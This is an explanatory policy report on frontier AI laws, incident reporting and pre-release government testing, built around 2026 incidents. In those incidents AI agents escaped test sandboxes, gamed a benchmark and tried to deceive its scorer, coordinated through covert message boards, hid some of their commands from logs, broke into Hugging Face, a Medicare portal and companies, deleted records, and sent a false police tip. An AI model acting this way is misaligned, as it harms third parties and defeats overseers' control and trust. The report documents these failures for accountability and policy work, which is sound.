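# How AI security incidents shape frontier AI regulation: model access, incident reporting and evaluation

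## Frontier AI, its regulators and the laws in force before the incidents

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and government programmes for the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Most of it is recent, and the oldest of the three US state laws on the subject dates from September 2025. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computer systems, including a software platform and a government health portal. Governments responded with controls on access to powerful models, duties to report incidents, and testing before release. Security officials and AI policymakers both supported such measures, often for different reasons. The measures drew on definitions, agencies and statutes that predated the break-ins.

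### Models, weights and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), lawmakers single out frontier models because these models could pose unusually serious risks, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. They are hard to define in law because a definition can be so broad that it burdens fairly harmless models or so narrow that it misses dangerous ones.

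Training adjusts a very large number of numerical values, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on rented hardware without the developer's knowledge. Companies that keep their weights private sell access over the internet, so they can monitor how customers use the model and cut off accounts. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up this control. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it if someone later discovers a danger in it.

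An AI agent is a model connected to tools and software so it can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result returns to the model as new text, which it uses to write the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. An agent's error can therefore take effect on a computer, possibly someone else's, before a person sees it, whereas a chatbot's error gives a person a bad answer to read.

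US agencies use the term "control incident" for serious cases in which an agent takes significant actions that breach the limits set on it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. In a press release of 20 October, the National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), gave as examples agents that get round network restrictions, move sensitive data elsewhere, or exploit a vulnerability to gain access to a system. (The release uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. US federal documents have used that term since an order of 29 September 2026, and it does not imply superhuman ability.) "Cybersecurity incident" is an older term for an event in which information or a computer system is the target of a compromise. One event can be both. If an agent under test breaks into a hospital's server, the hospital has a cybersecurity incident, the developer has a control incident,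 and each has evidence the other lacks.

### Security and the wider policy aims

Security means protecting systems and models from unauthorised access. It covers a hospital's server as well as a developer's model weights, which a thief could copy. The wider policy aims are to keep the public safe, hold companies accountable for what they build, and base laws on good information.

The companies hold most of that information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the resulting dilemma for legislators, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait. On the report's account, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) eases the dilemma by generating evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning behind them, and public bodies get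 the means to check.

The same log can help both security engineers and regulators. Suppose a developer tests an agent on a mock company network and logs every command, its time, and the address of each machine the agent contacts. One night the log shows a connection to a server outside the mock network. A security engineer who reads that entry the same night can cut the connection, cancel the password the agent used and warn the server's owner. A regulator who reads the log a month later would want to know whether anyone had told the agent to stay inside the network, whether the company's monitoring raised an alarm, and whether the events match what the company has published about its precautions. With logs from enough such cases, a legislature could judge whether containment fails rarely or routinely.

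The log may also contain working instructions for breaking into that server, so the engineer wants few people to see it, at least until the owner has fixed the fault. But accountability is a reason to publish it. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, offers one compromise. Developers may redact parts of the documents they must publish in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

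### The agencies

Four federal bodies share the work in the United States. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the government's testing and standards centre for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the centre evaluates models so that policymakers know what the industry is building, and that it works with some developers, voluntarily, on deeper analysis and safety checks.

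The NSA leads the government's work in cryptology, which includes intercepting foreign communications and protecting sensitive systems. Its Super Intelligence Security Center handles AI. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency also sets the cyber capability threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agency has an interest in both cyber defense and attack, and a model that finds unknown software flaws can help people defend networks or break into them.

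The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, defend their networks. The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies but does not supervise companies. The agencies' roles overlap in practice. For example, the NSA, CAISSI and CISA jointly issued the guidance, announced in the October release, on incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

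Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models. It cannot sue a company that fails to report. The EU AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and exercises the Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government announced in November 2025 and set up without enforcement powers, tests models and advises ministers and regulators.

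### The 2023 order and the compute threshold

The federal government introduced reporting duties for AI developers before any state did. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued in October 2023, required companies training models above a set level of computing power to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their safety test results to the government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when a Commerce Department rule that would have required quarterly reports was still a proposal.

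State law retains parts of the order. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by capabilities such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition of "catastrophic risk" that California, New York and Illinois now share includes similar versions of all three. The states also kept the order's general compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

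An operation here is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ of them every second, roughly the peak rate of a good AI processor, would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶. A hundred thousand such chips would need less than twelve days. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a standard language model as

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

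where tokens are the fragments of text on which the model trains. By that estimate a model with a trillion weights crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens. The state laws count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. They also require that the model be a "foundation model": trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks.

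### The laws already enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced its text. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the replacement, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes as the final version. Illinois followed with the third law on 6 July 2026. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws appear to be a deliberate set.

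The wording of the state laws supports him, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk almost word for word. In October, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compared the three statutes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common ground. The EU AI Act and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) also matter for the events of 2026.

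| Law | Who is covered | Date in force | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: those training a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large frontier developers: those that also had, with affiliates, over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for missing or false disclosure statements |
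| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same two thresholds | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by presumption, and of others that the Commission designates; no revenue threshold | 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
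| US, CIRCIA | Organisations in critical infrastructure sectors that meet the criteria in CISA's rule; no compute threshold | Enacted March 2022; reporting duties begin on the dates in CISA's final rule | CISA, which can refer cases to the Justice Department |

A US developer's duties depend on whether its revenue is above the threshold. Under SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The legislature said it made this distinction to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

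The penalties also depend on revenue. California's penalty clause and New York's main one apply only to large frontier developers, as did the penalty clause in the earlier, engrossed text of the Illinois bill. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has annual revenue below $500 million must therefore report incidents, but faces no civil penalty under these clauses if it fails to do so. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as did the engrossed Illinois text. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

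From 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contact persons, and pay towards the cost of administration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. California has no such requirement. In New York, the RAISE Act puts a new office of the Department of Financial Services in charge of the filings. The office can write further rules and fine a company $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives the filings. Neither law makes the filing depend on the model's safety, so it resembles a company registration more than a licence.

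Opinions differ on how much these statutes changed. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says SB 53 turned abstract debate into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, but concedes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. "Duty of care" slightly overstates what the statute requires, since it penalises a large developer for departing from a framework the developer writes itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), nevertheless finds signs of a consensus around publishing and implementing such frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

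The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, but it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that a model above it poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it. The US state laws allow no such discretion, which makes them easier to apply but more likely to become outdated. To address this, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must prefer tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. Computing power meets all three criteria well. A test of the model's capabilities would track the danger more closely, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

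CIRCIA places the duty to report an incident on the organisation whose systems are compromised, and it covers an AI developer only if the developer operates critical infrastructure. If an agent escaped from a test and entered a hospital's network, any duty to report would fall on the hospital under CIRCIA and on the developer under the state laws.

In June and July 2026, few of these duties could be enforced. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in effect. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not fine a provider for breaking them until 2 August.

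## The incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Frontier models alarmed officials before any of the break-ins became public. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic warned about the model's hacking capabilities and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards.

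Anthropic's documentation for the model describes a test in which researchers placed it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside, and instructed it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that it succeeded, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge, who was in a park at the time. The escape demonstrated the model's capability, since the researchers had asked for it, but the model went beyond its instructions when it also posted details of the escape online.

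A model that can escape a closed system can probably break into one, and a private company was deciding who could use this model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic had alarmed the Trump administration with its model's cyber capabilities, and Axios' sources described a government struggling to keep up with the technology. In the incidents that followed, nobody had told the models to attack the organisations they entered, though in April the obvious danger had been a criminal or foreign state with access to such a model.

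### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose system it was. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the breach affected customers' or partners' data. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

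The company's investigators had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own hardware.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. They had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. To measure the models' maximum ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left out the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only access to an internal store of software packages. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the store's software. They also used credentials they had found exposed in public to access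 four accounts on four other online services.

OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation whose sources said OpenAI did not notice for a week.

OpenAI had already had one warning in early July, when its agents overloaded the package store and caused an outage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI investigated and found that the agents had compromised the store. Staff then cleared a message board the agents had built, patched the flaw by 6 July and resumed training. Two days later the agents rebuilt the board using a different method.

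OpenAI then brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest outside account of the attack.

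OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in the shared package store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up the main message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to the others.

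The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks. But they inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next days working on ways to deceive or alter the scorer, and on 11 July this work grew into the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents joined the attack, which wound down the next day. OpenAI at first said the aim was to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, and that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

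METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is its most awkward finding for a regulator, because it means that a developer's log does not always accurately record what an agent did. OpenAI also set limits on METR's work. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting.

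### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had used another organisation's website to pass messages to one another before. In the spring they occupied a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about the case weeks before they said anything.

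The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission, though it is unclear which legal duty applied. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report arrived.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had identified three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. It notified its evaluation contractor, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of the three organisations when it published its account on 30 July. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

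In all three cases the models were attempting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online.

Anthropic judged in July that four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious damage. The model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the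 third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic initially considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but revised that judgement on 9 September. In a follow-up assessment, it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model's behaviour did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins partly to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records.

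The July search had missed some transcripts as well. While assembling material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The first known government victims were Australian. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records. The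 portal was one of at least four Australian government websites involved.

OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and test activity after the Hugging Face breach. It told the government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of what happened next. Staff, who checked the inbox once a day, read the email on 11 September. The agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Earlier that month the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

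Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public by 24 September. He called it "unacceptable" and said his government was considering legal and legislative responses, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The premier of New South Wales then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau.

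### Visa applications and a false police tip

Two further incidents involved US public bodies but no break-in to their systems. In the first, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. By August Anthropic had already found the break-ins from its cybersecurity tests and paused those tests, but the form-filling exercise was not one of them.

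Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The public learned of them the next day from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), which quoted a department official's account. Officials had processed none of the applications, and the department's systems remained secure. Anthropic's report, also published on 9 October, did not name the department.

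That report did cover the false tip. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form as if it were a person who might have seen someone relevant to a case. Its instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but did not mention forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

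Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. Police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. The department then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. It saw no sign of a breach or compromised data. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the incidents in its report as minimal. The police, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), replied that their safeguards did not make an AI system posing as a witness any less serious.

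### Dates and delays

| Event | Happened | Developer detected it | Those affected or government told | Public learned, and from whom | Delay from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–12 July | About a week after it began, by Reuters' sources | Hugging Face detected it itself by 16 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI | 5 days at most |
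| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring, for about two months | Weeks before 5 September | Commission has not given the date | By 5 September, from outside researchers and then OpenAI | Unknown |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September, from Anthropic | At least six months |
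| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | By 24 September, from the prime minister | 84 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, from a State Department official | 130 to 160 days for May; 38 to 68 for August |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, from Anthropic and the police | 81 days |

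Most of the delay came before the developer knew anything was wrong. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine more to report it. In the Medicare case, counting from 15 August, OpenAI took 58 days to find the intrusion and 26 more to report it. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting.

The companies explain that second part in similar ways. OpenAI says it meant to give Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic says it told the Philadelphia police as soon as its technical review was complete. In July, however, it had notified victims within three days of finding the break-ins. Victims at first need to know that someone has got in more than they need to know why. Anthropic's early account missed one incident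 and gave an explanation that the company later withdrew, but the two organisations it reached could start repairing their systems.

### Testing, unreleased models and reliance on developers

Many of these events happened during testing, and several involved models that no customer could use. The most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The models in Anthropic's cases included an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. The police tip was an exception because it involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale.

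Models being tested can also lack protections that customers' versions have. Anthropic's follow-up assessment found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three break-ins the company disclosed in July. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI likewise concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. A model can therefore pose a greater risk to outsiders during testing than after release, when some legal duties begin.

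Governments mostly depended on the companies to tell them about the incidents. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email, and the State Department learned of the visa applications from Anthropic. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic contacted them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal AI testing centre who now works at the oversight lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosures but argued that they showed the need for independent verification.

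A few cases came to light in other ways. Hugging Face detected its intruder, and outside researchers found the wiki. According to a September report by The Verge, relayed by Bot Mutiny, Google disclosed a May test only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. In that test, its Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites. Google says the model stopped each time. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

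## Government access to models before release in the United States

The US government's programme for examining frontier models before public release is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order responded to alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, not to the break-ins, since Hugging Face did not announce its breach until six weeks later. Some testing had already begun. In early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market. The order kept that aim but gave the leading role to the security agencies.

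### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the scheme. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up and required them to consult other officials, including those of NIST, CAISSI's parent body.

As a first step, section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. ExploitGym, the benchmark from which OpenAI's agents escaped, is an unclassified test of cyber capability. Developers can predict whether a model will meet the compute threshold in the state laws, but they cannot predict the result of the classified test without access to it. The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities, so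 a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but does not need anyone's consent. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) sets out a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive the model before the public. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, not from the public release, as press reports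 often suggest. It doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last. A developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September and might not release the model publicly until November.

Government access must come with rules that protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rules on use may matter as much as those against theft of the weights, because the order leaves it to the framework to settle whether the NSA may use a model it accesses this way in its own operations.

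Under section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed one through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls 3(c) the clause that matters most, but adds that the classified benchmark is infrastructure a future mandatory system would need.

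The clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. It does not restrict powers that Congress has granted elsewhere, such as export controls. Section 5(c) says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose review ran past 30 days could not sue under the order.

### The abandoned May draft

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. That draft gave the government up to 90 days for its review, according to Tom's Hardware; some in industry had wanted 14. Accounts differ on whether the review in that draft was compulsory. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) describes it as mandatory. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes submission as voluntary and presents the shorter review period as the change. IAPP's account is more likely, because Semafor reported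 that the draft would not have created a licensing regime.

Trump delayed the executive order hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and gave competition with China as his reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). He also said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

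People familiar with the decision gave less strategic explanations. One told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" and that his adviser David Sacks hated the draft too (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Semafor's sources said Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk publicly denied pressing for this. OpenAI supported the draft.

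These explanations are compatible, but none of them shows which passages Trump disliked. Twelve days later he signed a text that cut the review window from 90 days to 30. A 90-day review would have seriously delayed a company that might release several models a year.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, and on 3 August a White House official said that the work was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went through it with companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. The companies could not photograph or scan the document, according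 to Axios' *Scoop* on the framework's lack of incident reporting, so even they have had to rely largely on memory.

The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. An official acknowledged this but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on the August meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). Their account differs in places from the order.

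| | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as sources described it to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them after release |
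| Who reviews | NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting others | Various administration officials, with no single office in charge |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A 30-day period before release, with models as close to their public form as possible |
| Protection | Confidentiality, security and use requirements, details left to the framework | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

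The definition is the weakest part, because "state-of-the-art" changes with every release and "national security risk" could be read very broadly. According to one of Axios' sources, the government's position is that companies know when they are making a new frontier model. That may be true of the biggest developers, but a company just behind them has to guess whether its model qualifies.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes using public criteria, based on computing power or capability, to select models for classified testing. She cites the precedent of export controls on encryption, under which the government for decades published the regulated key lengths but kept its assessment methods classified. Such criteria would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but a developer could tell in advance whether to expect a review.

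Smaller developers had further complaints. The White House generally left them and open-source companies out of the discussions, so the largest companies could plan around rules their competitors had not seen. Excluding open models from review could help companies that publish their weights. But some of them fear losing business to closed models that customers regard as "government-approved", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

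The voluntary American scheme also leaves out open models, including some that worry the US government. Review before release is most valuable for open models because nobody can recall them afterwards. Many of the best are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The scheme has little influence over developers in China, but it could have included American open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that the administration was considering this.

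In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. They included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, which seldom agree on technology policy. The best case for secrecy, made by The Next Web, is that an adversary could learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it misses. That risk justifies withholding test questions and scores, but an attacker would learn little from the length of a review or the name of the office that conducts it.

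On 7 August, the nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participants under the Freedom of Information Act. It later sued four agencies for the records. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) states that new frontier models "are moving through the secret review process now". TechRadar reports that the group also wants an injunction against withholding unclassified records.

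There is little public evidence of the framework in use. In September, sources told Axios that companies still lacked answers to basic questions, including how to approach the government and who would see their models. A White House official replied that the government was still working with industry on implementation. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That question had become more pressing in late September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though nobody has shown that the American framework was the cause.

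### What officials gain from early access

The main benefit of early access for security agencies is more time to fix flaws. If defenders get a model that can find unknown flaws a month before others get it, they can use it to check important systems, report the flaws to the software's makers and start installing patches. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate this work.

However, a month's head start is often too short for small organisations to install a patch, and each hospital or water utility remains vulnerable until it does. The head start also ends when someone else releases a model of similar ability without a review. Nolan notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep releasing open-weight models that are close in ability to the leading American models.

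Access before release lets policymakers learn what the next models can do from tests that the developer did not run. An official who learns in September that a model can break into industrial control systems can warn utilities, or ask Congress for new powers, before the model goes on sale in November. But the order Trump signed does not require any report to Congress or the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reports that days after the signing the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. If the sources are right, fewer policymakers now see test results than before the order.

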